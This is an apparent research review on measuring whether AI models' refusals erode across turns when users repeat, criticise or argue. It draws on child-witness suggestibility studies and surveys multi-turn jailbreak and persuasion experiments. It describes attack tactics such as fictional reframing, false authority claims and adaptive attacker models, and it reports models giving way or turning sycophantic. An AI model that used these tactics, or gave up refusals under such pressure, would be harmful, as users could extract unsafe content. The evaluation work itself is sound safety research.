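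If repetition works by implying that an answer was wrong, it should work mainly when the asker could know the answer. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, tested this with four- and five-year-olds. In most versions, the child guessed which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter had either looked inside the cups or said she hadn't. After the guess, she asked in a neutral tone, "Is that your final guess?" and then repeated the question.

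Across four experiments, 62 of 112 children (55%) switched when the experimenter knew the answer, and 31 of 112 (28%) switched when she didn't. Poor memory or confusion about the task would affect both groups equally, so neither can explain the difference. Politeness is also a weak explanation, because in the first three experiments the children earned a point if their second guess was right, which gave them a reason to choose the cup they believed in.

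Bonawitz and colleagues explain the switching as a sensible inference. Adults tend to confirm right answers readily but hesitate to tell a child that an answer is wrong. A neutral follow-up is therefore more likely after a wrong answer, and a child can learn from it by Bayes' rule:

odds that the answer was wrong, after the follow-up = odds before it × P(follow-up | wrong answer) / P(follow-up | right answer)

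To see whether real conversations fit this picture, they examined transcripts of mothers talking with young children. Among the children's answers that drew a response and could be checked, mothers followed 35% of the wrong ones with a neutral query, usually a repeat of the question, but only 8% of the right ones. The ratio of about 4.4 is rough because it rests on only 12 such queries.

A child who has no idea where the sticker is starts with even odds of being wrong. The follow-up raises those odds to 4.4 to 1, or about an 81% chance, so the child should switch. A child who is 90% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9, and the same follow-up raises the chance of being wrong only to about 33%, so that child should keep the answer. If the asker doesn't know where the sticker is, the follow-up is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

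The model gives a reason why witnesses keep their answers about details they remember well, and it may also help explain the gap between laboratory and field. A police officer usually didn't see the event, but the interviewer giving the Gudjonsson scale has just read the story aloud. Lyon similarly notes that in such tests the child can tell that the interviewer knows the right answers.

However, the experiments used pure guesses, which are about as easy to unsettle as an answer can be. When Bonawitz and colleagues dropped the practice rounds, switching fell to 39% with an experimenter who knew the answer and 14% with one who didn't. Children still switched more often when the experimenter knew, but most kept their guess even then.

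### Open and closed questions

Repeating an open question can be useful. Memon and Vartoukian (1996), in *The Effects of Repeated Questioning on Young Children's Eyewitness Testimony*, staged an argument in front of 44 children aged five to eight and questioned them minutes later. The children gave more correct details when an open question was repeated (an average of 3.43, up from 3.04) and were no less accurate. Accuracy tended to fall when a closed question was repeated, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

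The conversational explanation fits this difference. Adults often repeat an open question, such as "What did you do at school?", because they want to hear more, and a child can respond by adding something. A closed question offers a fixed set of answers, so a child who thinks the adult wants something new has to pick a different one. Lyon reports that in two studies of real interviews, repeating a broad invitation to talk never led to a contradiction.

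The label "open" can mislead, though. Krähenbühl and colleagues asked each question five times in an experiment, and accuracy fell even though they described the questions as open-ended. In Krähenbühl's thesis, "open" includes questions such as what color a scarf was, which have one short answer and leave little to add.

Krahenbuhl and Blades (2009) found in *Does the Form of Question Repetition Have an Effect on Children's Recall* that children changed fewer answers when a repeated question kept the same wording. La Rooy and Lamb, however, suspected that word-for-word repetition implies more strongly that an answer was wrong, and British guidance advised interviewers to rephrase. Rewording may do more harm because it can change the question. The thesis found the lowest accuracy when an open question came back as a closed one, as when "What color was the lead?" became "Was the lead yellow?"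 The closed question gives a child who was content not to know a specific suggestion to accept or reject.

### Do warnings help?

Memon and Vartoukian warned half of the children in their study that some questions might come up more than once, which should help if children misread repetition as criticism. The warning brought no benefit, and the warned seven-year-olds were less accurate on open questions than the unwarned seven-year-olds. That gap was already there the first time they heard the questions, so it doesn't show that the warning made repetition more harmful. With only about ten seven-year-olds in each group, it could also be chance. Memon and Vartoukian suspected that the warning was too general and came too early, before the children had begun to describe the event.

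A specific reason for repeating a question seems to work better. In an experiment by Pauline Howie and colleagues, which Krähenbühl describes, some children heard that the interviewer had had trouble with the recording. They changed about as many answers as the other children, but the four- and five-year-olds made fewer changes from right to wrong, and both they and the seven- and eight-year-olds made more from wrong to right. The explanation gave them a reason for the repetition that had nothing to do with their answers.

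There is still little evidence on warnings. *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* (2016) reviewed five instructions that interviewers commonly give, including the caution about repeated questions. Only the instruction that the child may say "I don't know" had been studied much.

### One early change or a steady decline

When a question is repeated several times, most changes could come at the first repetition, as they did in the experiments with children, or each repetition could change a similar share of the answers that had not yet changed.

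Suppose 100 people answer a question and then hear it four more times. If 25 change their answer at the first repetition and nobody does so later, 75 people keep their original answer. If instead 7% of those who still hold their original answer change it at each repetition, the number holding it falls to 93, then 86, 80 and finally 75. Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns by comparing only the first and last answers, so they need to record every answer in between.

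An early change fits the conversational explanation, because the first repetition already implies that the answer was unsatisfactory and later repetitions add little. A steady decline could mean that pressure keeps having an effect with each repetition, but for a model's refusals, the resampling baseline alone could also produce that decline.

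## How to test whether a refusal weakens across turns

Before following a refusal over many turns, researchers can start with a simpler test of only two rounds, modeled on the Gudjonsson scale.

### A two-round test for refusals

There seems to be no published version of the Gudjonsson scale for refusals, so this test is a proposal. A tester gives a model 20 requests in one conversation. The model should refuse 15 of them, such as a request for a false doctor's note, and comply with the other five, which serve as controls. After the last reply, the tester sends negative feedback, for example that the replies weren't good enough and the model should go through the requests again. The feedback shouldn't give reasons, cite a policy or claim authority, since a model could reasonably treat these as relevant information. The tester then repeats all 20 requests word for word.

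Here Yield 1 is the number of the 15 improper requests that the model complies with in the first round, and Yield 2 is the number in the second. Yield 2 minus Yield 1 is the net loss of refusals. Shift is how many of the 20 replies change from refusal to compliance or the reverse between rounds.

| Type of request | Number | First round | Second round | Added to Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 9 | Refused | Refused | 0 |
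| Improper | 4 | Refused | Complied | 4 |
| Improper | 1 | Complied | Refused | 1 |
| Improper | 1 | Complied | Complied | 0 |
| Acceptable | 4 | Complied | Complied | 0 |
| Acceptable | 1 | Complied | Refused | 1 |

Yield 1 is 2 and Yield 2 is 5, so the net loss is only 3 refusals, even though Shift is 6. The model also refused one control the second time, which is a small sign that criticism unsettles its replies in general. If several controls had changed, calling the result a weakening of refusals would be misleading.

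If all the requests are in one conversation, earlier replies can influence later ones. Jordan found that even a refusal on an unrelated topic can change whether a model complies. The tester could avoid this by giving each request its own conversation and sending the feedback there. But the feedback would then criticize only one reply, and Gudjonsson and Clark expected criticism to have more effect when it covers a series of answers. Both formats are worth trying.

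Fifteen improper requests are also too few to compare models precisely. When Jordan measured how an earlier refusal changed compliance on Claude Opus 5, the margin of error was about 19 percentage points with 10 requests and 9 points with 60, using ten repeats of each. With 60 requests and only one repeat of each, the margin was about 13 points. Requests differ so much that adding new ones helps more than repeating the same ones. A test for models can include 200 questions, which would tire a person.

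### Separating criticism from repetition

Only part of the Shift of 6 in the example is due to the feedback. If the tester repeats the requests without feedback and the average Shift is 3, only the other 3 changes can be attributed to the feedback. This subtraction is meaningful only for averages over many runs, and the net loss needs the same correction.

Some changes will occur by chance alone. If a model complies with a request with probability *p* on each independent try, the probability that two replies differ is

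*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5, the chance of a change is one half, so six such requests would produce three changes on average. Since the changes would go in each direction equally often, the expected net loss would be zero. Net loss is therefore a better measure of erosion than Shift.

Repeating a request without comment is not quite neutral either. As *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out, a repeated question can imply doubt to a model as it does to a person. The children who heard that the interviewer had trouble with the recording suggest a way around this. A tester could tell the model that its earlier replies weren't saved. A fuller version of the test would use four conditions:

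- a cold request, to measure chance
- a repeated request with a harmless explanation, which adds the earlier conversation
- a repeated request without explanation, which adds the implied doubt
- a repeated request after negative feedback, which adds open criticism.

Comparing each condition with the one before it gives an estimate of what the added element does.

### Where the comparison with witnesses fails

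The Gudjonsson and Clark model explains yielding largely by uncertainty about the facts. A witness has to remember what happened, but a language model deciding whether to refuse has everything it needs to recognize the doctor's note as false in the request, which is still there when the user asks again. The explanation therefore fits a plainly improper request poorly, though it might fit borderline requests, such as those about copyrighted text, where it is unclear what the language model should do.

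Social compliance may be the closer parallel, since a person who gives in to end an argument has also learned nothing that justifies the change. But the term assumes a private opinion, and a model may not have one separate from its replies. A tester could ask the model, in a new conversation, whether it is acceptable to write such a note. If it still answers no, the pressure has changed its behavior but not its stated judgment. That would resemble social compliance, although the stated judgment is itself only another reply.

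Models also have a large practical advantage as subjects because they can start over for each test, whereas people remember the story and the criticism. The tester can also save the conversation after the first round and continue it in several ways, with criticism in one copy and a harmless explanation in another. The copies are identical up to that point, so any average difference in the later replies must come from what the tester said next. Starting over also rules out a counterpart to delayed suggestibility, because the model then has no memory of the questioning.

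### The resampling baseline

With more than two rounds, the resampling baseline matters more, because it rises with every try. If the probability of compliance is *p* on every try, the probability of a refusal is 1 − *p*, and the probability of *k* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one compliance is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a request with *p* = 0.05, eight independent tries succeed at least once 34% of the time, with no erosion at all.

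This baseline can be hard to beat. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reused 160 prompts from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's refusals. The original comparison reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, complied with 31% of the plain prompts on a single try, and that the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain prompt 50 times at a very high temperature and got at least one success on 83%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate, and some of the prompts were hardly harmful. The tests also used single messages, not conversations. Still, the result shows that it is misleading to compare many tries of a new method with one try of the plain request.

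The calculation has to be done separately for each request. Suppose a model complies 40% of the time with half of the requests and never complies with the rest. The average compliance rate is 20%, and the formula with *p* = 0.2 predicts that 83% of requests will succeed within eight tries. The true figure is about 49%, because half of the requests can never succeed. A researcher who used the average and then observed 60% in real conversations would conclude that the conversation had made the model more likely to refuse, when it had made the model less likely to refuse.

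Small probabilities are also difficult to estimate. If a model refuses a request on all 20 cold tries, its compliance rate could plausibly be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, at least one of eight tries would succeed about 70% of the time. Reducing that 70% to 8% takes about 300 cold tries, all refused. For requests that a model almost always refuses, cold tries may therefore make up most of the work in a study of erosion.

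### Hazard and survival

A total after eight turns doesn't show when the model gave way. Medical statisticians use survival analysis to study how long patients live after treatment, and the same methods apply to how long a refusal lasts. Let *T* be the turn on which the model first complies. The hazard is the probability that it complies at turn *t* if it has held until then:

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

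The probability that the refusal survives beyond turn *t* is the product of the chances of holding at each turn:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) provides data that can be used to calculate hazards, although it doesn't present its results that way. It tested eight models on 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, plans to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. Two further messages, fixed in advance, pursue the same goal in different words. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,565 produced unsafe advice at the second turn, a hazard of 54%. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 produced unsafe advice at the third turn, a hazard of 17%. About 39% of the conversations that began safely stayed safe through both turns (0.463 × 0.834).

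Many conversations in such studies end before the model fails. Statisticians call these conversations censored, because any failure would have come after the last recorded turn. The Kaplan–Meier method includes them in the calculation until they end. At each turn, it divides the number of new failures by the number of conversations that reached that turn without failing, and subtracts the result from one to get a survival rate. It then multiplies the survival rates together, as above. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies this method to conversations of up to ten turns to compare models before and after safety training.

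A good measure of how long refusals last is the average number of turns a model refuses before giving way, within a fixed limit, counting conversations that never fail as lasting the full length. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this measure, called restricted mean survival time, for agents that may end a task at any of 20 steps. It is better than the average number of turns a successful attempt took, which *MUSE* (2026) reports with a warning that it covers only the attempts that succeeded. Suppose model A gives way in 2 of 100 conversations, both times at turn 2, and model B gives way in 90 of 100, always at turn 6. The average over successful attempts makes model A look weaker, but with a limit of eight turns, the restricted mean is about 7.9 for model A and 5.3 for model B.

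That study also estimates how experimental conditions change the hazard, using the equation

log(*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))) = α*ₜ* + β*X*

α*ₜ* gives each turn its own baseline, and *X* codes the condition, for example 1 for criticism and 0 for a harmless explanation. β measures the difference between the two conditions at the same turn, so a β of 0.7 would mean that criticism roughly doubles the odds that the model gives way.

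### Why a falling hazard can mislead

In the medical conversations the hazard fell from 54% to 17%. This may simply be because the easy cases failed first, since the pooled hazard can fall even if models don't become firmer after holding out for a while. Suppose that 50 of 100 requests have a 40% chance of compliance on every turn and the other 50 have no chance. On the first turn 20 of the 100 succeed, so the pooled hazard is 20%. Of the 80 that remain, only 30 can ever succeed, and 12 of them do so on the second turn, so the pooled hazard falls to 12/80, or 15%. On the third turn it is about 11%.

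Pooling different models has the same effect. In Jamil and Schmitt's study, the share of initially safe conversations that later failed ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the conversations that reached the third turn came disproportionately from the more resistant models. The study also changed the wording of the request from turn to turn and didn't try the later versions in new conversations. The fall in the hazard could therefore have several causes, and the data can't show that any model became more resistant.

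A rising hazard (the chance that the model complies on a given turn after refusing on every earlier one) is more informative than a flat or falling one. If each request's chance of compliance stayed constant, the hazard pooled across requests could only stay flat or fall, so a rise means that something changed during the conversation. If the user's messages stayed equally forceful, the likely explanation is erosion. When the pooled hazard falls, researchers can repeat each request many times and estimate its hazard separately, or calculate how fast the pooled hazard would fall if every attempt were made in a new conversation.

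Studies that follow only conversations that start with a refusal are also biased, because a random change in the model's answer can only count as a weakened refusal. The two-round test avoids this by also counting improper requests that the model first accepted and then refused.

### A survival analysis of factual answers

The most detailed survival analysis of models under pressure examines factual answers rather than refusals. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) analyzed 36,951 turns from nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Each conversation began with a question the model answered correctly. They then challenged the model up to eight times, using tactics that ranged from misleading claims to emotional appeals and rudeness, and counted the first wrong answer as a failure.

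Li and colleagues wanted to know whether changes in what the user said could predict failure. They converted each user message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places messages with similar meanings close together. Abrupt drift is the distance between two successive messages:

*D*(*t*) = 1 − cos(**e***ₜ*₋₁, **e***ₜ*)

Here **e***ₜ* is the embedding of the message at turn *t*, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far.

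Abrupt drift was associated with a much higher risk of failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. That estimate assumes that drift multiplies the hazard by the same factor on every turn. A check showed that it didn't, so 4.7 is best read as a rough average. The challenges also came from fixed templates, so a large jump in meaning may partly reflect which kind of challenge came next, and the kind of challenge could be what caused the failure.

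Li and colleagues also report that cumulative drift is protective, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. They suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually. This finding is doubtful because cumulative drift grows with every turn. If the totals stop at the point of failure, surviving longer would itself produce higher drift. In their own comparison of risk groups, high drift also went with earlier failure. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift typically lasted 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for those at low risk.

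Their early-warning monitor is more promising. At each turn it estimates the probability of a failure within the next two turns,

Risk(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t* + 2) / *S*(*t*)

and raises an alert if this exceeds a threshold. On 140 held-back conversations, the monitor gave an alert before the failure in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the others. An alarm based on drift alone did worse, at 62% and 32%.

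About 87% of the conversations with an alert went on to fail, but 63% of all test conversations failed. Failures would be much rarer in ordinary use. If 1% of conversations failed and the monitor worked equally well, only about one in 26 conversations with an alert would fail. That could still justify a small step, such as checking the reply again, but not ending the conversation. Li and colleagues tested the monitor only on recorded conversations, so they don't know whether acting on an alert would have prevented the failure.

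### Scripted and adaptive pressure

Researchers also have to decide how the simulated user responds to each reply. In the studies by Parikh and by Jamil and Schmitt, the user follows a fixed script, so every model receives the same messages however it replies. This makes models easy to compare, but a scripted message may not address a good alternative that the model has just offered, and the messages can't be adjusted to exploit a weakness, as a determined user's would be.

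An adaptive attacker, usually another language model, reads each reply and tailors the next message to it. This test is tougher and more realistic, but each model faces different pressure. If the attacker also changes the request or adds new claims, the study no longer measures the effect of content-free pressure.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests how long 17 chatbots keep recommending outside help to a simulated user who has disclosed suicidal thoughts and turns the suggestion down. The user turns it down again only if the latest reply still recommended help, and the number of times this happens measures the chatbot's persistence. The user then changes the subject, which tests whether the chatbot returns to the recommendation unprompted. A similar script would work well for testing refusals, with the user insisting only while the model still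 refuses.

Attacker models can fail too, because they are often safety-trained themselves. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 declined about 85% of requests to write an attack message. Owiredu-Ashley trained a dedicated attacker instead, but it still declined on three turns, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In earlier, longer trials, the dedicated attacker gradually dropped its goal after about 15 turns and started thanking the other model for its insights.

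When the attacker fails to apply pressure, the tested model looks more resistant than it is. Suppose a model that has refused so far has a 10% chance of complying on each turn with real pressure, but the attacker applies none on 30% of turns. The measured chance per turn falls to 7%, and the share of conversations in which the model complies within ten turns falls from 65% to 52%. Researchers should count only the turns on which the model came under pressure.

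### Grading the replies

The simplest method is to score each reply as a refusal or a compliance, but someone has to decide how to count partial answers, and that choice can change the result considerably. In Larsen's experiment on repeated sampling, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label when partial compliance was a separate category. The figure fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. A Shift score would be just as sensitive to how partial answers are counted.

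Graded scores keep more information than pass/fail labels. ADVERSA uses five levels, from a flat refusal to a complete and usable answer. Three judging models disagreed mostly about whether a refusal was flat or soft, which doesn't affect whether the model complied. Grades can also show a refusal weakening gradually. Of the 224 medical conversations that failed at the third turn, 93 had already produced a partial disclosure at the second. A survival analysis still needs a cutoff for failure. *SaFeR-Steer* counts any safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 as a failure, which includes mildly safe replies. Results should therefore be checked with other cutoffs, as *SaFeR-Steer* does.

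A model that gives an unsafe reply may later return to safe ones, and a study of how stable its behavior is should also report how often this happens. In about a fifth of the medical conversations with unsafe advice at the second turn, the reply at the third was safe. Parikh counts a conversation as a failure if the model gives in at any turn, and survival analysis likewise stops at the first failure, so neither measures recovery. That is reasonable when a single harmful answer is enough to cause the harm.

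### How judge errors distort the results

Most studies use a language model as the judge, because there are too many replies for people to read. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the measured compliance rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of real compliances that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as compliance. Then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

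In their example, two models both comply half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so its labels give a compliance rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

A judge's false positives add up over a long conversation. If it wrongly labels 2% of refusals as compliance, and its mistakes are independent, about 15% of conversations will appear to fail within eight turns even if the model never gives way. Scoring cold retries with the same judge would correct for this only if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, which Jordan's data give some reason to doubt. On requests from public benchmarks, two judges disagreed about 18.3% of the replies to cold requests but only 11.1% of the replies later in a conversation.

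Judges can also label identical replies differently. Larsen's judge did so for 3.6% of pairs of identical replies from the model Qwen 2.5. At that rate, a 20-request test would show a Shift of about 0.7 even if the model repeated itself word for word. The rate for Llama 3.1 was only 0.4%, so an estimate of this noise for one model may not hold for another.

The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of replies from every model and condition. Two physicians labeled 400 of the medical conversations, and the automated labels matched their agreed verdicts 94.3% of the time. Jordan checked 100 replies, deliberately including many difficult ones. The automated judges were unanimous on 89 of these, and Jordan disagreed with them on eight. In seven of those eight, the judges had missed that the model complied. A bias in that direction would hide some erosion.

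Researchers also have to decide how much of the conversation the judge should see. Jordan's judges saw only the last request and the reply, so they couldn't favor one condition over another. That works when the last message contains the full request, but not when it is only "please". The judge in the medical study read everything up to the reply, because advice about a dose that is generally harmless can be dangerous for someone who has just said they will treat a serious infection alone.

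## What models do when users keep pressing after a refusal

Several studies have followed models through conversations with a persistent user. Together they show that the kind of pressure matters a great deal, though none was designed to separate erosion from the effect of repeated tries. Parikh compared the most models, using nine scenes with four scripted messages each, including the doctor's-note scene. Parikh developed the scoring on three scenes, then wrote the other six as a replication, with the predictions and statistical tests fixed beforehand.

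### Sixty models and nine scenes

Only four of the nine scenes involve a request that a model should refuse: the doctor's note, fake customer reviews, a reference letter signed in a former manager's name, and a thesis paragraph that leaves out three study sites. In two other scenes the user insists on something false, such as 5 × 9 = 54, and in the other three the user wants encouragement for a bad plan. A model that gives way in those five scenes is sycophantic, but it hasn't abandoned a refusal.

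Models gave way in 22% of the conversations in the original scenes and 34% in the replication. Newer and more capable models gave way less often. The rank correlation between how often a model gave way and its score on a public capability index was −0.64 in the original scenes and −0.69 in the replication (−1 would mean that the more capable of any two models always gave way less often). The pattern also held among models from the same company. Parikh can't say whether capability or recency matters, because the two are strongly correlated.

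In the replication, Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. These rates combine all three kinds of scene, and much of the difference between companies comes from a single message. In one scene, a student plans to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. Most models warned against it twice, but most apologized for the warnings when the student asked in the third message, "Can you just be happy for me?"

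Parikh counts that apology as giving way, and by this rule models gave way in 83% of the conversations in the nursing scene. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 did so in both runs, and seven gave way in no other scene. Without the nursing scene, the share of variation between models associated with company falls from 44% to 30%. Randomly shuffling the company labels gives about 16%, so the companies probably differ, but less than they appear to from the overall rates.

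It is debatable whether the apology is a failure. The models said nothing false, and Parikh accepts that many readers will find their behavior reasonable. Parikh decided which position a model should keep in each scene without drawing on company policies or a survey of users. On a second reading, 87% of the reversals in the nursing scene took back the warning without endorsing the plan. If only endorsements count as giving way in the encouragement scenes, the correlation with capability is still −0.67, so the result for newer models doesn't depend on which definition is used.

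The results are quite different in scenes where the model should refuse. In the replication, models gave way in 41% of the conversations about fake reviews, 18% of those about the reference letter and 7% of those about the thesis. For the reviews, 79% of these failures came in the first reply, much as with the doctor's note. About 32% of the review conversations therefore began with compliance, and only about 13% of those that began with a refusal gave way over the next three messages.

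By contrast, about four-fifths of the reversals in the nursing scene came at the third message, and all of those in a scene about quitting a job to day-trade came at the third or fourth. When users persisted, these models abandoned warnings much more often than refusals. This may be because a model can offer sympathy without doing anything forbidden, but there is no harmless way to write a false doctor's note.

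The tone of the pressure may matter too. Parikh dropped a trial scene about a loan because no model gave way in any of its 20 conversations. That scene ended with an accusation, which a model can deny while keeping its warning. The replacement, about an expensive shop lease, ended with pleas to believe in the user, and models gave way in 12 of 20 trial conversations. The two plans also differed, so this is only weak evidence that tone matters. Parikh deliberately kept scenes on which models disagreed, so they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often models give way in ordinary use.

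### Fifteen conversations with an automated attacker

In a March 2026 study, Owiredu-Ashley used an adaptive attacker model to test Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful tasks. Each model had one conversation of up to ten rounds per task, for a total of 15 conversations.

The attacker succeeded in four conversations, after an average of 1.25 rounds. Three came in the first round, before the model had refused anything. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 declined to write a phishing email but complied when the attacker presented the task as a security-awareness exercise. The attacker had changed the stated purpose, so even this case is not clear evidence of erosion.

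In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first, then settled at refusal by rounds 6 to 10. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have recognized the attack and become firmer. The refusals already in the transcript may also make another refusal more likely. The attacker, which was trained only on single messages, could also have become weaker, as it had in the longer trials.

Fifteen conversations are far too few to decide between these explanations. Of the 12 that began with a refusal, one later failed, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five conversations and the other models in one each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them. He warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of a model.

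### Urgency, authority and emotion in medical conversations

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a larger study, directly compares scripted and live pressure. It starts with 466 questions that patients might ask, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, and adds three follow-up messages to each. In the scripted version, the follow-ups appeal first to urgency, then to a false authority, then to emotion. In the adapted version, another model rewrites them to suit each reply but keeps the same order. In the live version, an attacker model chooses its own tactics. Sheoran and Hao tested GPT-4.1-mini in all three versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the live one, and measured the share of unsafe replies at each turn.

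| Model and pressure | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, scripted | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adapted wording | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Adapting the wording made little difference, but choosing tactics freely made a large one. The two models were about equally safe at the first turn but differed greatly in safety by the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Some models, then, seem to become more cautious when users persist.

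Each figure in the table covers a single turn, which makes it more informative than a count of conversations that eventually failed, since that count can only rise with more turns. If the request stayed the same and the conversation had no effect, the rate would stay flat. It rose for one model and fell for the other, which repeated tries can't explain.

The cause of the changes is less clear, because the follow-ups do more than apply pressure. Some claim an emergency or a medical qualification, which would be relevant if true, and the live attacker could also reframe the request. Sheoran and Hao did not test the later messages as opening requests, so some of the rise for GPT-4.1-mini may come from more persuasive wording that would have worked just as well at the start.

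Plainly restating the request is the closest this study comes to pressure without new content. The live attacker did this in 238 of its 466 second messages to GPT-4.1-mini. Sheoran and Hao don't report how often these restatements succeeded, but only about 104 second replies were safe. Even if all of those followed restatements, at least 134 of the 238 restatements (56%) drew unsafe replies, well above the 35% at the first turn. However, the attacker chose its tactic after reading the first reply and may have restated the request mostly where that reply was already unsafe. The figures are therefore consistent with repetition alone eroding refusals, but don't demonstrate it.

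Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also less resistant when the attacker was a second copy of Claude. At the second turn, 49.4% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when the attacker was GPT-4o-mini. The attacking copy's messages relied more on claims of medical authority and academic purpose than GPT-4o-mini's did. The later turns of this experiment are unusable because the attacking copy declined to write 32% of the third messages and 54% of the fourth, and the software passed these refusals to the other copy as if they were user messages. The second-turn results show that a low rate of unsafe replies against one attacker doesn't guarantee a low rate against another.

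Both tested models are now old, and GPT-4o-mini was both attacker and judge, which may have affected the scores. Other work gives some support to the general direction of the results. Sheoran and Hao cite a benchmark based on Japanese medical ethics guidelines in which the median safety score of 22 models fell from 9.5 to 5.5 over the conversation.

### Arguing a model into an essay

Users can also give the model reasons to comply. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) had one model try to persuade another to write a one-sided essay against scientific or historical consensus. The six topics were creationism, a flat earth, denial of human-caused climate change, opposition to vaccines, racial differences in intelligence and Holocaust denial. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, and each of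 the nine combinations had ten conversations per topic, for a total of 540.

The persuading model had five turns and instructions to make a new argument in each. If the other model kept refusing, the persuading model was to ask for the same case in the voice of a fictional character. It also came up with its own arguments, for example that other AI systems routinely handle such requests, or that refusing keeps readers from judging the case for themselves.

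The results varied greatly by topic. With Claude Opus 4.7 in both roles, the model wrote the essay in all 30 conversations about creationism, a flat earth and climate change, but in none of the ten about the Holocaust. Across all pairings, only one of 90 conversations produced a Holocaust-denial essay. The rate was low partly because Qwen3.5-397B, one of the three persuaders, never asked for the essay in its opening message on this topic. The other two usually did, and got no essay in 60 conversations.

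Most successes came early. The essay had appeared in 6% of conversations by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third, and the last two turns added only about two percentage points. In conversations with no essay so far, the chance of one appearing was 6% at the first turn, 17% at the second and about 5% at the third. The rise at the second turn means that something after the first reply made compliance more likely. It could have been the pressure, but it could also have been a new argument or the move to fiction, which changes the request.

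The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7 alone. Nogueira and colleagues describe the essays as ones that the models refuse when asked directly, yet Opus wrote them in 17% of its first replies. By the fifth turn the figure was 51%. If each of five independent tries had a 17% chance of success, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. That 61% is an overestimate because the chances differ so much between topics, but the rise to 51% doesn't by itself show that the conversation made Opus more likely to comply.

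The count of successes is also generous, since it includes essays written in a character's voice and essays that the model later withdrew. Opus often wrote the climate essay at full strength but insisted on a note calling it one-sided, even after the persuader had asked it several times to remove the note. Some people would call that a sensible compromise, and it is debatable whether a model should refuse to write a persuasive essay for creationism at all.

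A comparison of older and newer models agrees with Parikh's result. Average success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the persuader. Against Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and even smaller, they ranged from 13% to 48%. Size mattered much less within the newer generation, where success rates against a version with about 100 times as many parameters were at most nine points lower.

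In general, arguments may be more effective than insistence. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 topics in a companion study of opinions, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. The median rate of siding with the user was 50% when the user kept demanding an opinion and 79% when the user argued for one side. The study did not test refusals, but the result is a reason to treat argument and insistence as different kinds of pressure.

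### Single prompts compared with longer attacks

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and with 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations of several turns (Conley and Chang, 2026, *Proprietary Problems*).

Most models did worse in the longer conversations than on single prompts. The attack success rate rose from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 2.7% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Amazon's three Nova models did much better, and the rate for Nova 2 Lite fell from 34% to 8%, the lowest of any model in the longer conversations. A ranking based on single prompts would therefore misrepresent how well models handle a persistent attacker.

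Whether a model's reasoning mode is on can matter as much as the choice of model. In longer conversations, 88% of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded with reasoning off, compared with 43% with it on. Reasoning also lowered the success rate of single-prompt attacks, from 34% to 24%.

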